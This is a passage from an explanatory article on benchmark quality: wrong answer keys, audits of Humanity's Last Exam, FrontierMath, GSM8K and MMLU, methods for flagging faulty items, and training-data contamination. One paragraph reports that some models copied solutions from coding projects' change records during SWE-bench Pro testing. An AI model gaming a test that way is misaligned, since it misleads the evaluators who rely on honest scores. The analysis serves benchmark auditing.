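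Zhai and colleagues at Alibaba audited the entire benchmark. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its explanation separately. Several AI models also attempted every question eight times, and the researchers compared the results with the key. Internal experts then decided which questions were sound. If a fault seemed fixable, two independent teams proposed corrections, and the internal experts chose one or combined them.

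Of the 2,500 questions, 668 (27%) passed without changes, 1,143 needed a repair and 689 remained uncertain. More than 27% of the answers were right, because many of the repairs affected only the explanation, which graders normally don't use. Some questions remained uncertain partly because the team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought experts could settle disputes reliably. In engineering and the humanities, most of the questions that did not pass at first were uncertain rather than demonstrably wrong.

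The researchers then ran models on the text-only questions in the original and repaired versions:

| Model | All questions: original → repaired | Questions whose text or key changed: original → repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% → 48.2% | 19.0% → 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% → 46.8% | 20.0% → 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% → 43.3% | 14.4% → 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% → 38.8% | 14.2% → 48.2% |
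| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% → 38.2% | 14.2% → 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% → 36.4% | 7.9% → 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% → 29.0% | 8.3% → 43.1% |

Most of the models gained between 7 and 10 points overall, and DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5. The repair separated two models that had been tied but otherwise left the order unchanged. Some of the gaps changed. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.2 shrank from 5.6 points to 3.5.

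These results also allow an estimate of how many questions had faults that could affect a score. GPT-5.2 gained 9.95 points on all the questions and 38.04 points on the changed ones. If its results on the unchanged questions stayed about the same, the changed ones must make up 9.95 / 38.04, or about 26%, of the total. Four of the other models also give 26%, and the last two give 24% and 29%. The audits are easier to compare side by side:

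| Audit | Questions covered | What counts as a fault | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Chemistry and biology, text only | Published research directly conflicts with the answer | 29% |
| The makers | Biology, chemistry and health | Experts disagree, and one dissenter is not enough | 18% |
| The makers | Biology, chemistry and health | At least one expert disagrees | 25% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects | The question, key or explanation needed repair | 46% |
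| Zhai and colleagues | All subjects, text only | The question or key changed | About 26% |

The 46% and 18% figures measure very different things, so they do not contradict each other. The three figures that are closest to comparable lie between 25% and 29%, but the audits behind them cover different subjects, and the last one leaves out any faults among the uncertain questions. If about a quarter of the questions are faulty, a perfect model might score only slightly above 75% on the original benchmark.

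The gains that Zhai and colleagues measured may be inflated, because models helped to identify suspicious keys and suggest corrections, although experts made the decisions. If an expert accepted a plausible but wrong correction from a model, similar models would gain an undeserved mark. Alibaba also develops the Qwen models, but the repairs show no sign of having favoured Qwen3-Max, which gained less than most of the other models.

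Faulty questions also distort measures of calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Models taking Humanity's Last Exam must state their confidence, and a model that gives a correct answer with high confidence looks overconfident if the key is wrong. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs.

### Why hard benchmarks collect wrong keys

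FutureHouse blamed the high error rate on the makers' rule of accepting a question only if models failed it. The rule is meant to remove easy questions, but a model also fails when it answers correctly and the key is wrong. The rule therefore removes sound questions much more often than faulty ones.

Suppose that 5% of the questions submitted to a benchmark have wrong keys, and that a filter removes questions when models' answers match the key. The models match wrong keys 2% of the time and answer sound questions correctly 80% of the time. Of every 1,000 submissions, the filter keeps 49 of the 50 with wrong keys but only 190 of the 950 sound ones. The benchmark then has 239 questions, and about 20% of them have wrong keys, roughly four times the rate among submissions.

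In general, if e is the share of submissions with wrong keys, m the rate at which the filter models match those keys, and a their accuracy on sound questions, the share of wrong keys among the questions kept is

e(1 − m) / [e(1 − m) + (1 − e)(1 − a)]

The effect becomes stronger as models improve:

| Filter models' accuracy on sound questions | Wrong keys kept | Sound questions kept | Share of wrong keys |
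|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 49 | 475 | 9% |
| 80% | 49 | 190 | 21% |
| 95% | 49 | 47.5 | 51% |

When a model reaches 95% accuracy, about half of the benchmark's questions have faulty answer keys, even though the question writers were no more careless than before. Developers who want to challenge a better model therefore have to check the keys more carefully to maintain the same quality.

Checking is most useful after filtering, when there are fewer questions to review and a larger share of them are faulty. In the example with 95% accuracy, suppose reviewers find four in five wrong keys and discard no sound questions. About 10 wrong keys would remain among 57 questions, or 17%, which is still more than three times the rate among the original submissions. A five-minute check of a question that took a specialist days to write is unlikely to do this well.

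The results of Zhai and colleagues fit this explanation. After the repairs, every model did better on the changed questions than on the benchmark as a whole. GPT-5.2 answered 52.5% of the changed questions correctly, compared with 43.3% overall. This would happen if some fairly ordinary questions had passed the filter only because their keys were wrong. It could also happen if the corrections favoured the models' answers, or if many of the uncertain questions are faulty and lower the overall score.

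The same selection affects audits that start from a model's failures, such as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified. Those failures are a good place to look for faulty items, but the share of faulty items among them is not a reliable estimate for the whole benchmark.

### FrontierMath before and after its revision

FrontierMath had more thorough reviews than most benchmarks, yet its makers greatly underestimated its error rate. Expert mathematicians reviewed every problem, and Epoch AI then arranged second reviews of a random sample. These found that about 1 problem in 20 needed correction. Epoch AI compared this with the error rate of ImageNet, a well-known set of labelled images. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* gives another early estimate, 7%, which covers fatal ambiguities as well as mistakes in answer keys and scoring programs.

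By May 2026, a review with the help of AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*. After people had checked the results, Epoch AI released version 2 on June 12. The original benchmark had 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. The revision addressed errors in 147 of the 350, or 42%:

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
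|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |

The early estimates were most likely low because the problems are so difficult. A typical one takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A reviewer can find the argument convincing and still miss a small slip in a long calculation. Because FrontierMath asks for one exact answer, such a slip is enough to make the key wrong. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical.

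Earlier corrections had shown that a few faulty problems could noticeably affect scores. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in January 2026 Epoch AI found a fault in the grader for one Tier 4 problem and a mistake in the wording of another. Epoch AI re-marked old answers to the first problem and reran the stronger models on the second. GPT-5.2 Pro had solved the first, and it also solved the corrected second. Each problem was worth about two points because scores were based on 48 private problems.

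Epoch AI also found an error in one of its published sample problems. Several models had correctly answered the question as written, giving 281718171540, but the author had meant to ask something else. People who know what the author intended may overlook such an error because they read the intended question into the text.

According to Epoch AI, all scores are higher on version 2 and the rankings are similar. It does not seem to have published a full table of old and new scores, but several sources together allow a partial comparison. For GPT-5.4 Pro, the original scores are in Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and the new ones are in The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026). For GPT-5.5, the original score is in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* and the new one is in The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*,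 which cites Epoch AI.

| Model | Problems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 50% | 82.5% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 38% | 58.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | Tier 4 | 35.4% | About 75% |

The 32-point rise for the same model is roughly what the 1 − w rule predicts. If each of the errors in Tiers 1 to 3 was enough to fail a correct answer, a perfect model could have scored only about 57% on version 1, which is close to GPT-5.4 Pro's 50%. GPT-5.4 Pro would then have solved 0.50 / 0.57, or about 87%, of the sound problems. The same calculation for Tier 4 gives 0.38 / 0.62, or about 61%. Both figures are within five points of its scores on version 2.

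The calculation works less well for GPT-5.5, where it predicts 57% and the new score is about 75%. Chance could explain part of the difference, because Tier 4 now has only 41 private problems, which gives a score of 75% a margin of error of about 13 points. OpenAI also published the original score itself, and may have used different settings from Epoch AI's.

The errors also affected forecasts. Before the revision, Epoch AI had used repeated runs of several models to estimate that no more than 70% of FrontierMath was within their reach. With an estimated error rate of only 7%, most of the other 30% seemed too hard for the models. Many of those problems were probably impossible to get right, however many times a model was run, because the answer key was wrong.

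It is less surprising that the rankings stayed similar. Faulty problems shared by all models shrink the gaps between them but preserve their order, just as grader errors do when they affect all models equally. A true 10-point lead in Tiers 1 to 3 would have appeared as about 6 points. A benchmark with many wrong keys can therefore still be useful for choosing the better of two models, even when it is badly misleading about how much either can do.

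Version 2 may still contain errors that an AI-assisted review would tend to miss. A model is most likely to flag a key that differs from its own answer. If the key's author and the model made the same mistake, the key looks correct, and the model gets credit for a wrong answer.

### Keys that were once right

Unlike other wrong keys, an outdated key was correct when the benchmark was published and became wrong when the facts changed. Even a carefully checked benchmark therefore needs to be checked again.

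The most obvious outdated answers are those about facts that change, such as the holder of an office, the population of a city or the number of Saturn's known moons. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) studied five popular benchmarks of factual knowledge and found that a considerable portion of their items were out of date.

Professional guidance also changes. In 2016, the US Preventive Services Task Force recommended that women at average risk begin regular mammograms at 50. In 2024, it lowered the age to 40. A medical exam question written before the change may still have 50 as its key, so a model that follows the current advice would lose the mark. Such errors are especially worrying because someone might use the score to decide whether a model is safe to give medical advice.

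Changes in the law can also make answer keys outdated. The minimum age for buying tobacco under US federal law rose from 18 to 21 in December 2019, so the correct answer to a question about it depends on the date. Gema and colleagues warn that the law and accounting questions in MMLU could become outdated in this way. These questions depend on US rules but specify neither the country nor the date. The researchers also found machine-learning questions that relied on old knowledge of the field and might no longer apply.

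Outdated keys can make a newer model look worse than an older one. Suppose 10 of a benchmark's 100 keys are out of date, and two models each answer every question correctly according to what they learned in training. The older model, which learned the old facts, scores 100%, while the newer one scores 90%. Giving a model access to a search engine could lower its score for the same reason.

Adding a date to the question prevents this. "How many moons of Saturn were known at the start of 2020?" will always have the same answer. But it tests a model's recall of what was known in 2020, and users usually want to know whether the model's answers are correct today. Updating the key keeps the question useful, although scores from before and after the update are no longer strictly comparable. Adding a date also can't fix a question that was faulty from the start, such as the oganesson question, which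 specified the year 2002.

Benchmarks that use live websites can become outdated even if the facts don't change. OSWorld tests how well agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, do ordinary computer work. Some of its checks look for particular elements in a web page's code. When the websites changed their design, those elements moved or disappeared, and the checks failed even if an agent had done the task. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) estimated that these failures understated agents' performance by 28% in the benchmark's Chrome browser section.

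Websites can change, so two developers who run the same benchmark a month apart may get different scores for the same model. Stored copies of the sites would keep the checks working, but the tasks would gradually differ from those people face on the live web.

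## Finding and repairing faulty questions

MMLU has about 14,000 questions. If each one took a specialist ten minutes to check, a single pass would take more than 2,300 hours and require specialists in subjects from chemistry to philosophy. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) points out that grading faults take even more work to find, because the reviewer has to read models' responses as well as the question and the key. Most benchmarks are never systematically revised after release, and some get little checking before it. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 39 multiple-choice datasets and found that 23% reported no quality control.

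Reviewers therefore need a way to choose which items to check. A method for choosing them can be judged by its precision, which is the share of flagged items that are faulty, and its recall, which is the share of faulty items that it flags. Low precision wastes reviewers' time, and low recall leaves faults in the benchmark.

### Items that stronger models fail

One method needs only the marks that models have already received. Truong and colleagues start from the common practice of summing up a model in one number, its mean score. This makes sense if a single ability drives all the answers. More precisely, suppose that the total score captures everything the marks reveal about a model's ability, and that the marks on different items are independent once that ability is fixed. The chance of a correct answer must then follow the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

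P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the item's difficulty. The chance of a correct answer rises with ability on every item. The item-total correlation, which is the correlation across models between marks on one item and total scores, should therefore be positive. A negative value means weaker models tend to do better on the item than stronger ones, which suggests the item is faulty.

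In this invented example, five models have answered three items from a longer benchmark:

| Model | Total score | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 60% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 70% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 80% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 90% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Item-total correlation | | 0.87 | −0.58 | Undefined |

Item 1 behaves as it should. Item 2 is suspect. Its key may contain a common mistake that the stronger models no longer make. Item 3 has no defined correlation because its marks do not vary. A wrong key that no model matches produces this pattern, so the method can miss some of the worst items.

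With only five models, a correlation of −0.58 could easily be due to chance. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models with similar training tend to make similar mistakes and so add less information.

Truong and colleagues tested the idea on 997 items from GSM8K, using the marks of 90 models. Vendrow and colleagues had already checked this benchmark by hand for GSM8K-Platinum, a revised version released in 2025, and their labels mark 88 of the 997 items as invalid. (Truong and colleagues also give GSM8K's error rate as about 5%, but 88 of 997 is 8.8%.) The item-total correlation and two related statistics found the invalid items much faster than simpler measures, such as how much the models' answers varied. But each statistic missed some, and new finds quickly became rarer further down its ranked list of items.

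For a wider test, the researchers ranked the items in nine benchmarks by a related statistic, the average correlation between an item and each of the others. People with suitable expertise, including two medical professionals and a native Thai speaker, then checked the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark. The highest of the nine results was 42 faulty items out of 50 (84%). Random checking would find far fewer faults on most benchmarks. For example, a random 50 of GSM8K's 997 items would contain four or five of the 88 known faults.

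The faults varied. In MMLU's clinical knowledge questions, one answer key wrongly has blood lactate falling during intense exercise. A Thai exam question asks how many nouns a passage contains. The correct option should read "7", but the scanning software misread the Thai numeral as a 3. In GSM8K, the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question gave prices with two decimal places. AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark, has a prompt in heavy slang that asks for a character who is a scheming South Asian "bird" working in technology. Models that did not recognise "bird" as slang for a woman wrote about actual birds and scored higher, because their stories did not stereotype anyone.

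A sound question can also have negative correlations, because many benchmarks measure more than one skill. Suppose that a benchmark has 90 mathematics questions and 10 law questions, and that some developers have trained their models for mathematics at the expense of everything else. Those models get the highest totals but do badly on law, so the law questions have negative correlations even if they are sound. Truong and colleagues acknowledge this, and work out that correlations should stay positive if models that are better at one skill tend to be better at the others and no question rewards the lack of a skill. That is a safer assumption for a set of arithmetic problems than for the five MMLU subjects they pooled, which ranged from abstract algebra to US foreign policy. A false alarm only takes up some of an expert's time, provided that developers do not delete flagged questions automatically.

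Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, replace every option except the one marked correct with the name of an unrelated city. This should make the marked answer obvious, so they flag the questions that models still get wrong. The method can expose a garbled question or key. If the key is plausible but wrong, however, the method replaces the true answer along with the other options. Models will then probably pick the faulty key because it is the only sensible choice left, and the question won't be flagged.

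### When every model rejects the key

Another approach is to look for questions on which many models give the same answer, but the key has a different one. Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder did this for 5,406 MMLU questions, using twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI (EconoTimes, *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions*, 2026). On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer and it differed from the key.

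The researchers could resolve 63 of the 69 cases, and the key was wrong in all 63. The models' answer was right in 61 of these. Of the remaining two questions, one had no fully correct option, and experts chose a different answer for the other. In one question, Americans import a Chinese-made entertainment system, and the keyed answer was that both US net exports and US GDP fall. The twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. They were right, because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it subtracts from net exports.

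Even if all six unresolved keys are correct, the precision is 91% (63 of 69). The recall is much lower. Of the 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected among the questions, only 34 (40%) had drawn a unanimous objection. If unanimous objections identify the same share of all wrong keys, the 5,406 questions contain about 158 wrong keys. Correcting the 63 would leave about 95 and lower the error rate only from 2.9% to 1.8%.

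Recall is low because a single model that gives a different answer prevents a flag. If each of twelve models had a 95% chance of giving the right answer to a question with a wrong key, and their mistakes were independent, all twelve would give it only 54% of the time. At 90% each, the figure would be 28%. A lower threshold, such as eight models out of twelve, would catch more wrong keys but also flag more good ones.

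The independence in that calculation is unrealistic, and its absence creates a more serious problem. Models that learned from the same web pages can learn the same mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, express the effect for two models that judge whether claims are true. Let p₁ and p₂ be the rates at which they accept false claims, and ρ the correlation between their errors. The share of false claims that both accept is

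p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)] √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

If each model accepts 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, 1% of false claims are accepted by both models. If their errors have a correlation of ρ = 0.3, that share rises to 3.7%.

Choosing models from different developers does little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, reading their verdicts from the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, that share rose slightly.

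Models given the same instructions can also make the same errors. Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, had four models search company filings for a certain kind of loan condition. About one in twenty of the filings that all four marked as lacking the condition did contain it. Gun traced all 16 misses in the sample to rules the four models shared, such as which parts of the filing to read. In a benchmark audit, a question that had lost its diagram could similarly lead every model to the same guess.

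Letting the models confer makes their agreement less informative. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) found that, on medical questions, consultation raised the share with a unanimous wrong answer from 14.8% to 27.0% for one model and from 18.2% to 25.6% for another. Models used as auditors should therefore answer separately.

A unanimous objection from the models is stronger evidence of a faulty key when models rarely make the same mistake on that kind of material. Suppose that 300 of a benchmark's 10,000 keys are wrong and that the models unanimously give the right answer to 40% of those questions, which produces 120 justified objections. If they also agree on the same wrong answer to 0.1% of the questions with correct keys, they raise about 10 unjustified objections, and 92% of all their objections are justified. If they do so on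 2%, they raise 194 unjustified objections, and only 38% of the total are justified. MMLU is now easy for leading models, so it probably resembles the first case. A benchmark of research-level questions could be closer to the second, and changing its keys to match the models' consensus would then replace many correct answers with wrong ones.

### Models that audit the key

A model can also check whether each item's key is right. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 review the first 100 GSM8K questions, along with their keys and several models' responses. About 30 were invalid, nearly all because the grader had rejected correct answers. They report a precision of 98% for o1's verdicts. Finding such faults is tedious for people, but a model can do it easily because it only has to compare the meaning of two answers.

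Medical answer keys are harder to judge. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks and then had Claude Opus 5.5 audit 612 of the keys. The auditor saw the question, the options and the key, but not the models' answers or why the question was chosen. It picked its own answer before rating the key. A second reviewer, told to defend the published key, re-examined every key the auditor flagged, and the flag stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key.

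| Questions | Audited | Flagged at first | Flag stood | Wrong or outdated | Ambiguous, or another answer equally good |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four leading models disagreed | 445 | 68 | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| All twelve models failed | 107 | 68 | 65 | 19 | 46 |
| All twelve models succeeded (random sample) | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The instruction to defend the key guards against an auditor that finds fault too readily, and it removed 11 of the 136 flags. It can't improve recall, because the second reviewer sees only items the first has flagged. It also doesn't protect against mistakes both reviewers share. HLE-Verified and OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro also used models to find suspicious items, but people made the final decisions. Nananukul and Kejriwal released the remaining 125 flags for review without having a clinician check them.

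Outside MMLU, agreement between models can be much weaker evidence that a question or its key is faulty. On 94 of the questions that all twelve models failed, at least eight models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The two reviewers faulted the question or key in 59 of these cases (63%). One of the 94 questions asks whether the Barthel index, a measure of how well patients manage daily activities, is adequate on its own for judging the outcome of a stroke. The key is "yes", and all twelve models answered "no". Nananukul and Kejriwal treat such cases as candidates for review, not as confirmed errors.

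Only 25 of the 125 faults were wrong or outdated keys, which a developer can simply replace. For the other 100, the developer has to reword the question, drop it or accept several answers.

Removing all 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points. The order stayed the same, except that two DeepSeek models previously tied at 86.83% ended up 0.3 points apart. Much of the rise was inevitable because no model had answered 65 of the flagged questions correctly. Dropping those 65 adds about 1.9 points to the two DeepSeek models' scores and can't change the order.

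### Repairs that change the order, and repairs that add faults

Repairs to GSM8K had a much larger effect on one model, DeepSeek-R1. According to Truong and colleagues, the revision that produced GSM8K-Platinum moved it from third from the bottom to second among the models compared. Leading models answer nearly all of GSM8K's sound questions correctly, so the faulty ones can determine how those models rank.

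Faulty questions can reverse the ranking of two models. In an invented example, model A answers 99% of the 909 sound questions correctly and matches the key on 30% of the 88 faulty ones. The figures for model B are 96% and 80%. On all 997 questions, A scores 92.9% and B scores 94.6%, but on the sound questions alone, A leads by three points.

This also explains why the repairs to FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam changed the ranking so little. A repair changes the order of two models only if the gap in their number of correct answers is larger on the faulty questions than on the sound ones. Models still differ widely on the hardest benchmarks, but on an old, nearly solved benchmark their scores are so close that a few dozen faulty questions can determine the ranking.

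A repair can also introduce faults. Balepur and colleagues built BenchMarker, a toolkit that uses language models to check multiple-choice questions for three problems: the question appears online, the options give away the answer, or the question breaks any of educators' 19 rules for writing exams. They applied it to 12 benchmarks and also examined earlier repairs, which usually fixed the targeted problem but added others. MMLU-Pro, for example, is a harder version of MMLU with additional wrong options written by a language model. Scores fell as intended, but some of the new options were implausible, and some questions ended up with more than one correct answer.

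The second fault is easy to introduce. MMLU-Pro went from four options to as many as ten. If each of six new options has a 1% chance of being correct by accident, about 6% of the questions will have an extra right answer. The developers might not notice, because they wanted the repair to lower scores, and a second right answer also lowers them. BenchMarker's results support this concern. Models were less accurate on questions that broke several writing rules, and removing those questions changed the rankings more than removing random ones would.

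BenchMarker's verdicts on single questions are less dependable. GPT-5, one of the best of the 23 models tested as judges, agreed with human annotators at a κ of 0.50 on writing errors and 0.61 on giveaway options. Some rules also concern style, such as putting numerical options in order, so a question can break one and still have a clear and correct answer. The toolkit is most useful for comparing a benchmark before and after a repair, since the same checks can run on both versions.

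### Wrong keys that models match

Developers often look for faulty keys among the questions that their models fail. This saves work but biases the corrected score upwards. Someone may correct the key when it marks a model's right answer as wrong, but when the model gives the same wrong answer as the key, the question counts as a success and nobody checks it.

Checking only the questions a model fails can inflate its score, because reviewers miss the wrong keys that the model matched. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong keys. A model answers 855 of the 950 sound questions correctly. On the other 50, it gives the right answer 40 times and matches the wrong key 10 times. It scores 86.5%, although it answered 89.5% of the questions correctly. If reviewers check its 135 failures and correct the 40 faulty keys they find there, its score rises to 90.5%, which is one point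 too high. The remaining error favours models that match many wrong keys, including any that learned those keys from a leaked copy of the benchmark.

Pooling the failures of many models reduces the bias, because reviewers then check a key if even one model contradicts it. But they have more keys to check, and they still miss wrong keys that every model matches. All three ways of choosing items share this weakness. A wrong key that strong models match more often than weak ones has a positive item-total correlation, models can't unanimously contradict a key that any of them matches, and a model auditor that makes the same mistake as the key will approve it.

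GSM8K may be an example. The GSM8K-Platinum review used disagreement among models to choose which questions to check. An expert guided by Truong and colleagues' statistics later found 16 invalid questions that the review had missed. Some of the 16 may be grading faults, though, which the review did not look for.

The best check is to have experts review a random sample of the questions that the method did not flag, including ones where every model's answer matched the key. Nananukul and Kejriwal's audit included 60 questions that every model got right by the key, and the auditor flagged none. But finding no faults in 60 questions is still compatible with a fault rate of up to about 5%, or around 70 of the 1,448 questions where all twelve models matched the key. Finding none in 300 would lower that limit to about 1%. The experts should also write down their own answers before they see the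 key, since a key based on a common misconception will look right to anyone who shares it.

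## Training-data contamination and how much it raises scores

A benchmark with a correct answer key and a flawless grader can still overstate a model's ability if its questions were in the model's training data. This often happens by accident, because developers train models on vast amounts of web text, some of which contains benchmark questions. The effect on a score ranges from nothing to tens of points, depending on what benchmark material was in the training data, how often it appeared and how late in training.

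### What counts as contamination

Suppose again that a benchmark asks how many pencils are in 48 boxes of 25. A model could have met this item in four ways:

| What the model saw | Example |
|---|---|
| The question alone | A worksheet with the problem but no answer |
| The question with its answer | A web page that gives the problem and "1,200" |
| A semantic duplicate | "A builder has 48 crates of 25 bolts. How many bolts is that?" |
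| Benchmark material passed on by another model | Practice problems written by an older model that had learned the benchmark |

Seeing only a benchmark's questions in training helps a model least, because it still has to work out the answers. Text generated by another model is the hardest to trace, because it can omit both the benchmark's name and its wording. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and synthetic data can remain in the training data after a developer removes every exact copy of the questions.

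Benchmarks built from public software projects can also leak through the projects' own documents. The tests for one SWE-bench Verified task, from the web framework Django, check for a setting called `edit_only` that the issue doesn't explicitly require. While working on the task, GPT-5.2 wrote that this setting might have been added around version 4.1. OpenAI concluded that the model had information from the release notes.

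Contamination is different from learning the subject. A model that has learned multiplication from a textbook can solve the pencil problem and many others like it. The two are hard to separate because a semantic duplicate of a benchmark question is also an ordinary exercise. A useful test is whether the model also improves on questions outside the benchmark that need the same ability.

Training aimed at a benchmark's format falls between contamination and ordinary training. A developer might train a model on thousands of short word problems because GSM8K consists of them, or teach it to put its answers in a box. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues called a related practice "training on the test task". No test item has leaked, and the model may have improved, but its score will rise more than its general ability in mathematics. Comparing it with a model that had no such practice is then misleading.

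A model can also find the answers during the test. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, dropped SWE-bench Pro from its rankings after finding that some models had copied solutions from the coding projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. This problem is separate from contamination and easier to fix, because the tester can remove the records and rerun the test but can't easily remove what a model has learned.

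### The arithmetic of inflation

Let a be a model's accuracy on items it has not seen, b its accuracy on items it has seen, and c the share of the benchmark it has seen. The score is the weighted average of the two accuracies:

score = (1 − c)a + cb = a + c(b − a)

Suppose a model correctly answers 50% of uncontaminated questions (a = 0.5) and 90% of contaminated ones (b = 0.9), and 30% of the benchmark is contaminated (c = 0.3). Its score is 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.62, which is 12 percentage points higher than it would be without contamination.

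Since b cannot exceed 1, contamination can add at most c(1 − a). A model that would score 95% without contamination can gain no more than five points, even if it has seen every item. Contamination can therefore narrow the gap between models. If a second model has a = 0.8 and the same b and c, it scores 0.83, and its true lead of 30 points shrinks to 21.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, measured a and b directly. They trained small language models from scratch and inserted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks at random points in the training data, holding back 10,000 questions for comparison. The last column below applies the formula to their largest model, with 1.6 billion parameters, for a benchmark of which it had seen 30%:

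| Times the model saw each question | Accuracy on those questions | Score if it had seen 30% of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.1% | 52.1% |
| 4 | 67.6% | 56.7% |
| 12 | 82.3% | 61.1% |
| 144 | 95.4% | 65.1% |

The difference b − a measures the effect of exposure only if the seen and unseen items are equally hard. Bordt and colleagues could assume this because they chose the items themselves. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) points out that easy items are more likely than hard ones to appear in ordinary training data. A model might therefore score 80% on the seen items and 50% on the unseen ones without having memorised anything.

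Recent experiments show that seeing some items can greatly change a model's accuracy on the rest. The reading is also valid only if that accuracy stays the same.

### A new twin for GSM8K

One way to estimate how much contamination raises scores is to write new questions that closely resemble the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote the 1,205 problems in their new test, GSM1k, without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems and had to write a new one that took a set number of steps to solve. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Finally, they removed problems until the sizes of the answers matched those in GSM8K.

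Several checks suggested that GSM1k and GSM8K were about equally hard. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, people completed an average of 4.36 GSM1k problems and 4.07 GSM8K problems, so GSM1k may be slightly easier. Two models whose training data predated GSM8K each scored about the same on both sets.

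The worst-affected models scored about 8 points lower on the new problems in GSM1k, and almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them. But these models did more than repeat memorized answers. Phi-2, for example, lost 6 points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

The leading models of the time, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop on GSM1k. Their developers may have removed GSM8K from the training data, or the models may have been good enough to solve the problems anyway. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and it seems unlikely that the company cleaned the data for that model alone. The best models already scored above 95% on GSM8K, so by the formula, even complete exposure could have added only a few points. A small drop on GSM1k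 is therefore good evidence that a model's score was not much inflated, though the model may still have seen the benchmark.

Memorised test problems explain only part of the drops. A model usually assigns a higher probability to text it was trained on. Zhang and colleagues found that models that gave GSM8K's text a higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the relationship was loose, with a rank correlation of 0.36. A model called Math-Shepherd had one of the largest drops but gave the text a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with synthetic data, which may have exposed it to GSM8K's solutions but not the problems. The Llemma models had almost no drop, although their developers had found a few GSM8K problems in the training data.

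Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on its items, by collecting training data that resembles them or by releasing whichever version of the model scores best on the benchmark. Comparing a model's scores on GSM8K and GSM1k reveals these effects only if they raise the GSM8K score more than the GSM1k score.

### Qwen2.5 and MATH-500

In 2025, researchers noticed that reinforcement learning could raise the mathematics scores of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models even when the rewards were random. The same training did little for Meta's Llama models. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that the Qwen models already knew the answers. They gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word:

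| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva Math | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the incomplete MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama. A related Qwen model was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It filled in the rest of the question, which asks when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7.

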